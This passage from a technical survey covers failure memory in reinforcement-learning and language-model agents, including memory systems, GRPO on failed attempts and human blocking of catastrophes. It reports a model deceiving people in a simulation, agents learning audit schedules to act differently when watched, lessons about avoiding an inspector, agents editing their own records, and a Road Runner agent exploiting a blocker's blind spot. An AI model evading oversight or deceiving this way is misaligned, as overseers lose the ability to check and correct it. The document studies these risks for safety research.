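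The tests used three small grid worlds with one, two or three lava crossings, where only reaching the goal earns a reward. With the critic alone, the agent had few accidents but stayed near the start and never earned a reward. With the memory added, it explored the whole grid and reached the goal. It entered lava more often than with the critic alone, but much less often than agents without any safety mechanism. Its rewards were the highest in two of the three worlds, though they varied widely between the three runs in the harder worlds. The results do not show whether a better memory could have let the agent reach the goal without the extra accidents.

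Averaging the distances from the current state to the sampled records works only if all unsafe states lie close together. Suppose that five of the ten sampled records are at a distance of 1, and the other five, which come from a different kind of hazard, are at a distance of 6. The average is 3.5, so the agent concludes that it is safe despite five close matches. The training loss is meant to prevent this by pulling all unsafe states into one region. This worked in the test worlds, where lava was the only hazard. The encoder was trained only on the world with one crossing, but it also separated safe from unsafe states in the other two. A lookup that used only the nearest records would not need all hazards to lie in one region.

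### Speed, false alarms and outdated records

An agent that searches its memory before acting must finish the search before its next action is due. A robot that makes 50 decisions per second has 20 milliseconds to embed its state, find neighbours and score its options. Hsu and colleagues shorten the search by dividing the records into groups, with the number of groups close to the square root of the number of records. With 10,000 records, the agent compares its state with 100 group centres and then searches about 100 records. Searching without groups gave similar failure rates in their tests. García and Fernández use a tree that divides up the state space, which works best when a state consists of only a few numbers. Doan and colleagues always compare ten randomly sampled records, but the sample can miss the relevant one.

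MICE avoids the time limit by searching only during training. With 1,000 stored states and 20,000 new steps, it computes 20 million distances per iteration. The random projection reduces the computation for each distance, and in Gao and colleagues' tests it did not lower the reward or increase violations. The trained policy no longer needs the memory, but it also cannot use it to look up anything it later forgets.

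The effect of a false alarm depends on the design. In FEMA, the agent still takes one of its policy's candidate actions, so an irrelevant match does little harm unless it happens at nearly every step. In MICE, a false alarm raises the cost estimate and can discourage the agent from visiting a harmless area at all. Outside robotics, *Learning When to Remember* (2026) reports a 75% false-positive rate for a coding assistant that retrieved memories by similarity alone, tested on cases chosen to look like stored ones without being relevant.

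A failure memory can also become outdated as the policy improves, like the labels of a fear model. FEMA limits this problem by storing actions along with states, so a walking robot can return to a position from which it once fell, as long as it moves differently. A recovery action in Hsu and colleagues' buffer depends even less on the old policy, because physics determines whether a single movement steadies a block. The recovery action becomes outdated only if the task changes, for example when the robot has to handle a heavier block.

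One response is to let records lose influence with age. *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (2026) describes a robot that ranks past experiences with a decay factor that favours recent ones. It then mixes the remembered action with the one its policy proposes:

$$a = (1-\eta)\,a_{\text{actor}} + \eta\,a_{\text{experience}},$$

where $\eta$ depends on the state and lies between 0 and 1. Mixing is risky when two different actions are both safe. If the policy would steer left around a tree and the remembered action steers right, equal weights send the robot straight into it. Decay also has the drawback of a short memory, since a disaster that happened once, long ago, ranks below many recent trifles.

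Because memory is limited, García and Fernández remove the least-used cases, and they acknowledge that this can lose valuable experience of unusual situations. Their agent then treats those situations as unknown and calls the baseline controller, so losing a record makes it more cautious. An agent that stores failures becomes less cautious when it loses a record, because after deleting its only record of a crash, it treats the place where it crashed like any other.

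## Failure memory in agents built on language models

In an agent built on a large language model, the model reads and writes text, and other software turns some of its output into actions, such as clicking a link, running a program or moving a robot. The agent can store a failure as a sentence and later add that sentence to the prompt, the text the model reads before it acts. The sentence is stored outside the model's weights, which stay fixed, so later training cannot overwrite it. Developers can also train the weights on failed attempts. The agent then doesn't need to look up past failures when it acts, but later training can make it forget them.

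### From a failed attempt to a written lesson

Reflexion (2023) is an early method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model writes a short reflection on a failed attempt and reads it before trying the same task again. *Large Language Models Are Semi-Parametric Reinforcement Learning Agents* introduces Rememberer, which also leaves the weights unchanged. It learns from both successes and failures, and can use past episodes for different goals.

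*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared Reflexion with a standard agent with no memory of earlier attempts. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent acts through text commands, Reflexion raised the success rate from 29% to 47% with the model Llama-4-Scout and from 73% to 98% with Gemma-4-31B. The benefit depends on the model and the task. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. Reflexion also helped this model in ALFWorld but lowered its average score in WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 41.8 to 25.2.

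*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) extended the idea to a stream of different tasks. Suppose a user asks a web agent how much they spent in a shop last year. The agent opens the order history and reports the total for the first page of orders, although the list has two more pages.

The same language model, given a different prompt, then judges whether the attempt succeeded. Its input includes the request, the agent's steps and answer, and the final web page, but not the correct answer. If it labels the attempt a failure, it is prompted again to explain why the attempt failed and how to prevent this in future. The model may write up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence summary and a few sentences of advice. One lesson might be to check for further pages before adding up a list. The prompt includes an instruction to leave out particular websites and requests, so that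 the lessons apply more widely. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) prints a version for household tasks with an added instruction to prefer concrete recovery procedures to abstract principles.

The system stores the lessons with an embedding of the user's request. When a new request arrives, the system finds the most similar earlier request and copies the lessons from that attempt into the prompt. It also tells the agent to discuss at each step whether to use them. The next time someone asks for a total, the agent may therefore look for a second page. Each new attempt, successful or not, adds lessons, and the system never deletes any.

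This lookup compares requests, whereas the lookups described earlier compare states. An agent that once deleted the wrong product while tidying a catalogue would probably retrieve the lesson from that mistake for another catalogue task, but it might not while processing a refund, even if it was about to press the same delete button.

Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites. The success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-Bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs, the two Gemini models gained 4.6 and 3.4 percentage points. These figures measure only task success, not harmful actions along the way.

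### How much the failures contribute

ReasoningBank stores lessons from successes as well as failures, so its overall gain does not show the value of remembering failures. Ouyang and colleagues therefore tested it without the lessons from failures on WebArena's 187 shopping tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent solved 39.0% of the tasks without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with both. Lessons from successes thus added 14 solved tasks, and lessons from failures added six more.

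Failures did not help every kind of memory. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which turns attempts into step-by-step instructions, scored 44.4% without failed attempts and 42.2% when the researchers added them. AWM was built to imitate successes, so the failed attempts gave it bad examples to follow.

Three other systems provide similar comparisons. Yin and colleagues built Anchor, which tests each lesson before storing it, and evaluated it on ALFWorld. *MAGE* (2026) combines a model's own correct solutions with corrections written by a teacher model, and uses the school mathematics problems of GSM8K as its test. *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026) compares a memory of successes with a memory of failures on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

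| System and test | Both | Successes only | Failures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank, WebArena shopping | 49.7% | 46.5% | – |
| Anchor, ALFWorld | 96.3% | 86.8% | 83.8% |
| *MAGE*, GSM8K | 88.2% | – | 80.4% |
| *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents*, HotpotQA | – | 50.8% | 51.6% |

Anchor gives the clearest support for storing failures, since removing them lowered performance by almost ten points, though removing successes lowered it by even more. The other differences are hard to distinguish from chance. In *MAGE*, the spread without successes was ±12.7 points, and on HotpotQA the 0.8-point advantage for failures is smaller than the spread of ±1.1 for successes. A record of a failure rules out one approach, but the agent still has to find another, so it makes sense that the two kinds of record work best together.

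In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) question whether an agent should use computation to judge attempts and write lessons when it could use it on the task. They compared an agent using ReasoningBank, limited to 10 steps per task, with an agent that had no memory but could take 15 steps and received slightly shortened page descriptions. Over three runs on four WebArena sites, the agent without memory solved more tasks with every model.

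| Model | No memory, 15 steps | ReasoningBank, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.7% | 24.6% |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 42.1% | 37.0% |

It also used less computation with two of the three models. On WorkArena, a set of office tasks, the two agents tied at 55.6%. When Hajimiri and colleagues gave both agents five more steps on three WebArena sites, ReasoningBank did not score higher on any of them.

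The comparison shows that an agent can get a similar or larger gain by working longer. It does not show that the lessons are useless, because the agents differed in the number of steps. This matters for accidents because extra steps help an agent recover from a wrong click but cannot undo a payment or a deletion. A benchmark that checks only whether the task ended well gives the same score to an agent that avoids a mistake and one that makes and then repairs it.

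### Agents that copy their own errors

Some agents store whole attempts and use them as examples, without drawing lessons from them. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three such agents: one writes code to answer questions about patient records, one plans a car's path and one identifies network attacks. They found that the more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output, an effect they call experience-following. This helps if the stored output was right, but an agent that stores a wrong output may copy it, store the copy and then copy that too.

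Each agent used GPT-4o-mini to attempt 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, and the experiments varied which attempts the agent added to an initial memory of 100 or 180 records. The table gives accuracy for the patient record and network attack tasks, and the share of sufficiently accurate paths for the driving tasks.

| New attempts stored | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
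| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new. To test whether errors in the records caused this, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent and replaced each output with the correct path before storing it. When the agent stored everything, the gap between this version and the ordinary one widened over time, as expected if errors accumulate.

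Their remedy is to leave failures out, which seems to contradict the results with Anchor and ReasoningBank. The results differ because a failed path in the driving agent's memory looks like any other example, while a lesson in ReasoningBank describes what went wrong. An agent that stores failures therefore needs to label them clearly and correctly.

The driving results measure accuracy, not safety. A path counted as a success if its average distance from the recorded path over three seconds was below a threshold, so the agent could fail on an empty road or pass while coming too close to a pedestrian.

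### Wrong verdicts and wrong lessons

ReasoningBank's labels come from its judge, which Ouyang and colleagues found to be 72.7% accurate on the shopping tasks. They also simulated judges with accuracies from 50% to 100%, and found that success rates differed little when the judge's accuracy was between 70% and 90%.

Hajimiri and colleagues found more mistakes. Depending on the model and the website, 30% to 60% of the attempts that the judge labelled successes had failed, and 17% to 41% of those it labelled failures had succeeded. Calculated from their figures, the judge's accuracy for Gemini 3 Flash on the shopping tasks was only about 53%, well below the range in which accuracy made little difference. With labels this poor, an agent stores many warnings against methods that worked and many recommendations of methods that failed.

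A better judge might not solve the problem, because the judge's input leaves out the pages the agent visited on the way. In the order history example, the final page and the answer did not show whether the agent had read all three pages. The agents also mentioned their retrieved lessons 8 to 12 times per task on average, so a bad lesson could mislead them at many points in a task.

Even when an attempt is correctly judged a failure, the agent may misdiagnose the cause. For example, a web agent might fail to submit a form because a required field is empty, but conclude that the submit button does not work. In later attempts, it would then look for another button. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026), which deals with agents that run research experiments, assigns the diagnosis to a separate agent, the curator. The curator reads the files left by the finished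 attempt instead of the failed agent's own account, which may present the failure as a near miss. The research agent then reads all the records before it proposes its next experiment.

Anchor tests what a lesson does to the agent's behaviour. After an attempt, the model picks out up to five important decisions, marks each as good or bad, and writes a lesson for it. Anchor then returns the agent to the situation before the decision and computes the probabilities of its possible actions without the lesson, $P$, and with it, $P'$. It measures the difference as

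$$M = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \bar P) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P' \,\|\, \bar P),$$

where $\bar P$ is the average of the two distributions and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures in bits how far one distribution lies from another. If the agent has two options and a warning lowers the probability of the bad one from 0.75 to 0.25, then $M$ is about 0.19 bits.

Most of the 2,785 lessons from ALFWorld hardly changed the action probabilities, and some lessons about mistakes made the agent more likely to repeat them. Anchor stores a lesson about a mistake only if $M$ is at least 0.12 bits and the lesson either lowers the probability of the bad action by a set amount or makes a different action the most likely one. With the model Qwen3.5-27B, this selection reduced the number of stored lessons by 41%. Anchor solved 96.3% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 92.5% for the best alternative.

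The condition about the most likely action can admit a lesson that makes a mistake more likely. Suppose the agent made a mistake that had a probability of 0.05. A lesson that raised this probability to 0.40 would change the distribution by 0.14 bits, but the other action would still be the most likely, so Anchor would accept the lesson. In ALFWorld, the test also uses only the first token of each action, which is usually the verb. It would therefore reject a lesson that changed only the destination, such as putting a dirty plate in the sink instead of the cupboard. And because the same model identifies which actions were mistakes, a lesson based on a wrong diagnosis can pass the test by being persuasive.

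Wang and colleagues argue that deleting a wrong lesson may come too late. If the lesson about the submit button has already led to several odd attempts, the agent may study those attempts and write the same lesson again, a problem they call error reproduction. Their method, Anti-Persistence, keeps only the attempts and their outcomes. For each new task, the agent either reads similar attempts directly or writes temporary advice from them and discards it afterwards. One form of advice compares failed attempts with a successful one, if one exists, and explains what to avoid. The agent chooses among these options by their past results on similar tasks, minus a penalty for writing advice.

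Anti-Persistence had the highest average success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. Storing attempts also beat storing lessons in seven of the nine. These results support keeping the original records, but they do not prove that earlier lessons cause similar later ones. Wang and colleagues support that claim with associations between earlier and later lessons. Their method does not completely break this cycle, since an attempt made under bad advice stays in memory.

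Repeated rewriting can spoil lessons too. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied memories in which a language model continually rewrites past attempts into general lessons. The memories became more useful at first and then less so, and some ended up worse than no memory. The lessons were often faulty even when the attempts behind them were useful.

### Records that go out of date

A correct lesson can become wrong when the environment changes. Advice about where to find a refund form becomes outdated when the shop redesigns its website, but ReasoningBank would keep it indefinitely. Records can go out of date even faster. Hajimiri and colleagues also tested a method that stores successful sequences of clicks as small programs and reruns each one before saving it. With GPT-5.4-mini, 72% of these programs failed immediately on the shopping site, often because reloading the page had changed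 the identifiers of its buttons. In over half of these cases, the agent finished the task by other means and the system saved the broken program as verified.

*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) proposes storing the conditions under which a safety record holds. Each record would describe the situation, the action, how others responded, the consequence and any recovery, along with the record's assumptions, source and date. When the sensors, the policy or the traffic rules change, the system could recheck the record, give it less weight or delete it. For example, a near miss caused by a dirty camera would matter less after someone fits a better camera. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper presents no experiments.

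Xiong and colleagues tested a simpler rule, which deletes a record if the agent has retrieved it often enough and the average result on the tasks that used it was poor. When they judged results against the correct answers, the rule raised accuracy on patient records from 38.9% to 42.7% and on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%.

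Deleting records with low average success rates could harm a memory of failures, because a good warning comes up mainly in difficult situations. Suppose an agent fails in 80% of such situations without a warning and in 40% with it. The warning halves the failures, but its average success rate is only 60%, so a rule that deletes records below 70% would remove it. A fair test would compare results with and without the warning in similar situations.

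### Blocking unsafe commands to a robot

Almost all of these experiments measured task success. Zhao, Du and An (2026) instead measured harm avoided in *Learning Safe Robot Planning from Unsafe Experiences*, a paper presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop. They gave a safety memory to a Jackal, a small wheeled robot. A language model plans the robot's actions with ConceptGraphs, which represents a scene as a graph of objects and their relations.

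The memory has two parts. One stores individual violations, each with the command, the scene, the harm and the time. The other stores general rules drawn from them, such as blocking a push if the object is fragile. Before the robot carries out a command, the system compares the command and the scene with both parts, using embeddings and the graph of objects. In one example, the language model generated a command to push a glass vase. This matched a stored violation with a score of 0.91, so the system blocked it and prompted the model for another. The model then generated a command to drive around the vase.

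Zhao and colleagues started the memory with ten violations and tested it in 50 scenarios.

| Method | Safety rate | Task success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety system | 52% | 98% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 78% | 89% | 11% |
| Safety memory | 94% | 97% | 3% |

If the safety rate is the share of safe scenarios, 24 scenarios were unsafe without a safety system, 11 with fixed rules and 3 with the memory. Task success can be misleading. Without a safety system, the robot completed 98% of its tasks but was safe in only 52% of the scenarios, so it must have succeeded unsafely in nearly half of them. The memory blocked fewer harmless commands than the fixed rules did, which explains most of its advantage in task success.

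Zhao and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. With 50 scenarios, a measured rate of 94% is compatible with a true rate between about 84% and 98%. The result also depends on how closely the scenarios resemble the ten violations already in the system's memory. A record of a broken vase should help the system recognise the risk of breaking a wine glass, but it is of little help with a hot stove. Over 200 interactions, the memory grew to 78 violations, which the system condensed into 12 rules. The 78 records may include commands that the system blocked, so they are not a count of accidents.

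### Training the weights on failed attempts

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, a common method is group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. GRPO compares it with the rest of the group by computing an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

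where $G$ is the number of attempts and std is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If one of eight attempts succeeds with a reward of 1 and the others fail with 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. (Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The model then learns nothing from the failures, though any additional term that keeps it close to its starting point can still affect it. A larger penalty does not help, because if every failure gets a reward of −100, the mean is −100 and the advantages are still 0.

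Groups in which all eight attempts fail are most common on the tasks where the model most needs to improve. If the model succeeds on 5% of its attempts, all eight fail in 66% of groups. At a success rate of 1%, all eight fail in 92% of groups.

Rare accidents cause the opposite difficulty. Suppose an agent does its task safely 999 times out of 1,000 and causes serious harm once. About 99.2% of groups of eight attempts then contain no accident and provide no information about it. When a group does contain one, the harmful attempt has an advantage of −2.65, which produces a strong correction. But standard GRPO trains only on recent attempts and then discards them, so the correction has to last until the next accident. The Pong agent without a replay buffer had the same problem and kept relearning how bad a catastrophe was.

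One way to learn from a group of failures is to compare each reward with a fixed standard instead of the group's mean. Every failure then has a negative advantage, and training makes it less likely. However, this does not indicate what the model should do instead. Suppose the model chooses among four approaches with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and only the last one works. One fairly large training step against the first approach changes the probabilities to about 0.44, 0.44, 0.11 and 0.011. Nearly all of the lost probability goes to the second approach because it was already the most likely of the remaining three. The model would also have to fail with the second and third approaches before the correct one became likely.

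Another way is to store earlier attempts and replay them. If the model once solved the task, adding that success to seven new failures restores the advantages of 2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each failure. The same could work for accidents, since adding a stored accident to seven safe attempts gives the accident an advantage of −2.65 each time.

Replaying an old accident interacts with a safety limit in GRPO. For each token, the method computes the ratio $\rho$ between the current probability and the probability when the model made the attempt, and maximises

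$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big).$$

The clip function replaces values outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer limit. If $A$ is negative and $\rho$ is below 0.8, the result no longer depends on $\rho$, so training on that token stops. Replaying a stored accident would thus reduce the probability of each harmful token by about a fifth and then have no further effect, unless other training raised the probability again. This would guard against forgetting, but it would keep the probabilities only slightly below their values at the time of the accident. To make the accident unlikely, developers would have to lower the 0.8 limit or refresh the stored probabilities.

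When all attempts fail, an agent can also use written lessons. *Reflect After Failure* (2026), which concerns agents for spatial tasks, notes that relative advantages provide little guidance if all attempts share the same failure. Its method has a language model compare the attempts and write lessons from the failures, so a group of attempts can add to the memory even if all of them failed. If at least one attempt succeeded, the method also stores the strategy of the attempt with the highest advantage.

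### Risks of remembering

In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) argues that episodic memory could make agents safer, because people could inspect what an agent did, but that it also creates four risks. He prefers memories that people can separate from the rest of the system, partly because nobody can reliably remove an experience once training has put it into the weights.

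The first risk is deception. To keep up a complicated lie, an agent has to remember what it did and what it told people. DeChant cites an experiment that put GPT-4 under pressure to break the law in a simulation. The model deceived people about three times as often with a text scratchpad as without one. This is weak evidence about episodic memory, since a scratchpad also gives the model room to reason.

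Agents may also retain information that their users want kept private, such as what a household robot has seen at home. They may use memories in unpredictable ways. DeChant imagines a robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour and later walks into the neighbour's flat to fetch some, because it did not understand that the owner had asked permission. Finally, memory can make an agent more aware of its own situation. It could learn when safety audits take place and what they check, and behave differently during them.

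A memory of failures could make this last risk worse. If an inspector stops an agent from taking a forbidden action, ReasoningBank's judge would probably label the attempt a failure and prompt for a way to avoid the same result in future. The useful lesson is not to take the forbidden action, but the model could equally generate a lesson about avoiding the inspector.

DeChant proposes four safeguards:

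- people should be able to understand the memories;
- users should be able to add and delete them;
- users should be able to detach them from the rest of the system;
- agents should not be able to edit them.

Plain-text lessons stored in a separate file largely meet the first three. They do not fit the last one well, because in ReasoningBank and Anchor the agent's own model writes the lessons, and Anchor also merges and deletes them. DeChant worries that an agent whose reward depends on its own records could get more reward by changing them than by behaving better. A log that ordinary software writes would be safer in this respect. Anti-Persistence comes closer to such a log, since it stores attempts and outcomes but no lessons.

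DeChant also suggests that users could add records of bad actions as warnings, including actions the agent never took. The ten violations in Zhao and colleagues' robot memory served this purpose. But he notes that harmful examples in a prompt can override a model's safety training, and that retrieved memories might have the same effect. Xiong and colleagues' agents readily copied stored outputs, so a bad example without a clear label could teach the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

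Because of error reproduction, deleting a bad lesson may not fully remove its influence. The user would also have to find and delete every attempt the lesson shaped, which is possible only if the system has recorded which lessons the agent read before each attempt.

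## Avoiding the first failure, and measuring safety during learning

A failure memory can stop an agent from repeating an accident, but only once it contains an example of one. An agent that starts without any knowledge of danger has to cause the first accidents itself, and in some tasks even one is too many. The first examples can instead come from a person, a simulator or another agent. It is hard to tell whether these examples help, because the common measures of safety during learning can rank the same agents differently.

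### First and repeated failures

Suppose an agent fails 500 times during training, and these failures fall into 50 kinds, such as hitting a particular wall or slipping on a particular slope. Then 50 are first failures and 450 are repeats. A memory that perfectly recognised every recorded kind, and nothing else, would prevent at most the 450 repeats, or 90% of the failures. It could not prevent the 50 first failures, because each happens before the memory has a record of that kind.

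The split between first and repeated failures depends on which failures count as the same kind. In a task with continuous states, an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. If two failures had to occur in identical states to count as the same kind, all 500 failures would be first failures and the memory would prevent none. If every collision with a wall counted as one kind, there might be only five kinds, and the memory could prevent up to 495 failures.

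Broader matching also causes more false alarms. Suppose it prevents 20 of the 50 first failures but raises an alarm on 1% of safe steps. Over a million steps, that is about 10,000 false alarms, or 500 for each first failure it prevents. This may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the agent choose another of its policy's actions, as in FEMA, but not if each alarm requires a human to respond.

The limit of 450 also holds only if preventing repeats changes nothing else. An agent that no longer dies at the first obstacle will reach the second, where it can fail in new ways, so a good memory can increase the number of first failures. Both Lipton and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues report totals that do not separate first failures from repeats, so the totals do not show how much of the improvement came from recall and how much from generalisation.

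### Measures that disagree

Cumulative failures are the total number of accidents during training. A second measure, the failure rate of the final policy, covers only the finished agent. Some researchers compare the average cost per episode with a permitted budget. Others add one to the number of successes and to the number of violations, then take the ratio of successes to violations, as in Recovery RL. The table shows three made-up agents that each train for 10,000 episodes.

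| Agent | Failures in training | Final failure rate | Successes in training | Successes per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes often at first, then never | 400 | 0% | 8,000 | 20 |
| Crashes occasionally throughout | 100 | 1% | 6,000 | 59 |
| Hardly leaves its starting point | 0 | 0% | 50 | 51 |

The third agent has the fewest failures and the second has the best ratio, but only the first ends up both safe and useful. The first agent is the obvious choice in a simulator, where its 400 crashes do almost no harm, but that many crashes would rule it out for a real car.

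Experiments have also produced agents that seem safe because they do very little. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run forward and avoid an obstacle in its path. With PPO, the robot had few collisions at first because it had not learned to run as far as the obstacle. Its collision count later rose suddenly.

Failure counts also depend on the definition of a failure. In two of the navigation tasks that Bharadhwaj and colleagues used, the agent has a health counter that starts at 25 and drops by one for each step inside a trap. A failure is recorded only when the counter reaches zero. An agent could therefore spend 24 steps in traps in each of 1,000 episodes without a recorded failure.

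A cost budget permits some unsafe steps. Gao and colleagues, for example, gave MICE a budget of 25 per episode in Safety Gym. If each unsafe step costs 1, the agent can take 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or 250,000 over a training run of 10 million steps with 1,000-step episodes. Because the budget applies to the average, the agent could also take no unsafe steps in 24 episodes and 625 in the next.

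Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, use a stricter measure, which does not let safe steps compensate for unsafe ones. (They are not the team that studied how language-model agents copy their own errors.) Each state $s$ has a cost $c(s)$ between 0 and 1 and is unsafe if the cost exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, the cumulative violation is

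$$C(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\big(0,\; c(s_h^k)-\tau\big).$$

With a threshold of 0.5, an episode of two steps with costs of 0.9 and 0.1 is within the limit on average, but its step-wise violation is 0.4. This measure adds up the cost above the threshold at each step and does not count unsafe steps, so 40 steps with a cost of 0.51 each also give a violation of 0.4.

### An agent that assumes every action is safe

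Xiong and colleagues use this measure to study an agent that initially treats every action as safe. Their algorithm, Safe UCBVI, is for problems small enough to store in tables, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. It records the average of the noisy costs observed in each state. For each state, action and step of the episode, it also records every state that has followed.

Before each episode, the algorithm marks a state as unsafe if its average cost, minus an allowance for uncertainty, exceeds the threshold. The allowance shrinks as the agent visits the state more often. The algorithm then works backwards from the end of the episode and marks a state as potentially unsafe if every action there has at some point led to a marked state. In each unmarked state, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value among those that have never led to a marked state.

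A single recorded transition into a marked state is therefore enough to exclude an action, no matter how often the action has gone well. Episodic control has the opposite bias, because its table keeps only the best return for each action in a given state, so one success can hide many failures.

Let $T = KH$ be the total number of steps. Xiong and colleagues prove that, with high probability and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the cumulative violation is at most of the order of

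$$\sqrt{ST} + S^2AH^2.$$

The first term grows with the square root of training time, so training for 100 times as long makes it 10 times as large and cuts the violation per step to a tenth. This term reflects noise in the cost signal, because the agent may need many visits to tell whether a state's cost is just above or just below the threshold. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed margin $m$, the term $S/m$ replaces $\sqrt{ST}$, and the bound stops growing with time, apart from logarithmic factors. A crash that a sensor detects reliably would meet this condition.

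The second term covers first encounters. The agent can encounter a new next state at most $S^2AH$ times, and each encounter can cause violations in up to $H$ steps. Even in a small problem with 100 states, 4 actions and episodes of 50 steps, the term is 100 million. The violation cannot exceed 1 per step, so the bound guarantees nothing for roughly the first 100 million steps, or 2 million episodes.

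Xiong and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's expected loss of reward, compared with the best safe policy, is always at most 1/24 of the largest possible total, then its expected violation is at least of order $\sqrt{ST}$ in some problem. The condition on reward excludes agents that stay safe by doing nothing useful.

The upper bound also requires that some policy can avoid unsafe states with certainty from the start. Adventure Seeker does not meet this requirement because its normally distributed noise could in principle carry the player off the hill from any position.

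Bharadhwaj and colleagues derive a similar result for their conservative safety critic, with total failures growing in proportion to $\sqrt{SAT}$. The result requires the designer to lower the permitted failure probability over time, in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$. But their experiments kept this probability fixed, usually at 0.03, which would allow three failures per 100 episodes indefinitely.

### Starting with labelled examples

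An agent can start with examples of danger already in its buffer. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested this in the task where a car has to avoid traps, giving each method 1,000 transitions labelled safe or unsafe according to whether the car was inside a trap. Every method failed less often with these examples than without them, and the improvement was especially clear for the conservative critic. The paper reports the results as curves, without failure counts.

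The examples amount to only two episodes of driving. After 500 episodes, they would make up 0.4% of the experience collected, so they probably help mainly at the beginning, when the critic would otherwise have no examples of danger.

The labels also mark every step inside a trap, whereas in ordinary training the agent receives a failure signal only when the car's health runs out. Part of the improvement may therefore come from more detailed labels rather than from having examples in advance. Labelling the same number of transitions only by whether the car had died would help separate the two effects.

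The examples came from the same environment in which the car then trained. If the traps had moved, labels based on map positions would have marked harmless places as dangerous and missed the new traps, while labels based on the car's distance from the nearest trap could still have been correct.

### A human who blocks dangerous actions

A person can recognise a dangerous action before the agent carries it out, which gives the agent an example of a failure without the accident. In the experiments by Saunders and colleagues, a human blocked such actions in a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours, and then a classifier that imitated the human took over. The game received a safe action in place of each blocked one. To avoid missing catastrophes, the researchers could start with a threshold so low that the classifier also blocked many harmless actions, then raise it until the agent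 could learn the game.

The experiments also included two other Atari games, Space Invaders and Road Runner. In Space Invaders, a catastrophe meant shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it meant losing a life on the first level. Agents without an overseer had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which would still mean 1,600 deaths over 16 million frames. The human could prevent all these catastrophes at the last moment, without playing the game well.

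Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time required as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $\rho$ the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In Pong, this comes to $0.8 \times 166 \times 120$ seconds, or about 4.4 hours. It was this short only because an untrained agent is reckless. After 200,000 frames, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 observations. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

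Human oversight also takes longer when dangers lie deep inside a task. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a human would need at least a year to watch that many frames.

In Pong, the classifier also worked for agents it was not trained on, and it blocked every catastrophe even for an agent previously rewarded for causing them. Road Runner was harder, because the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by playing the second. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. This position looked unlike the training examples, and the classifier did not block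 the deaths. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without an overseer.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the classifier, which lowered the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Borrowed examples are therefore especially likely to become inadequate when the blocker's mistakes lead to more reward, because reinforcement learning then favours whatever behaviour the blocker fails to recognise. A test on examples from early in training may not reveal this gap.

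### Recognising danger further ahead

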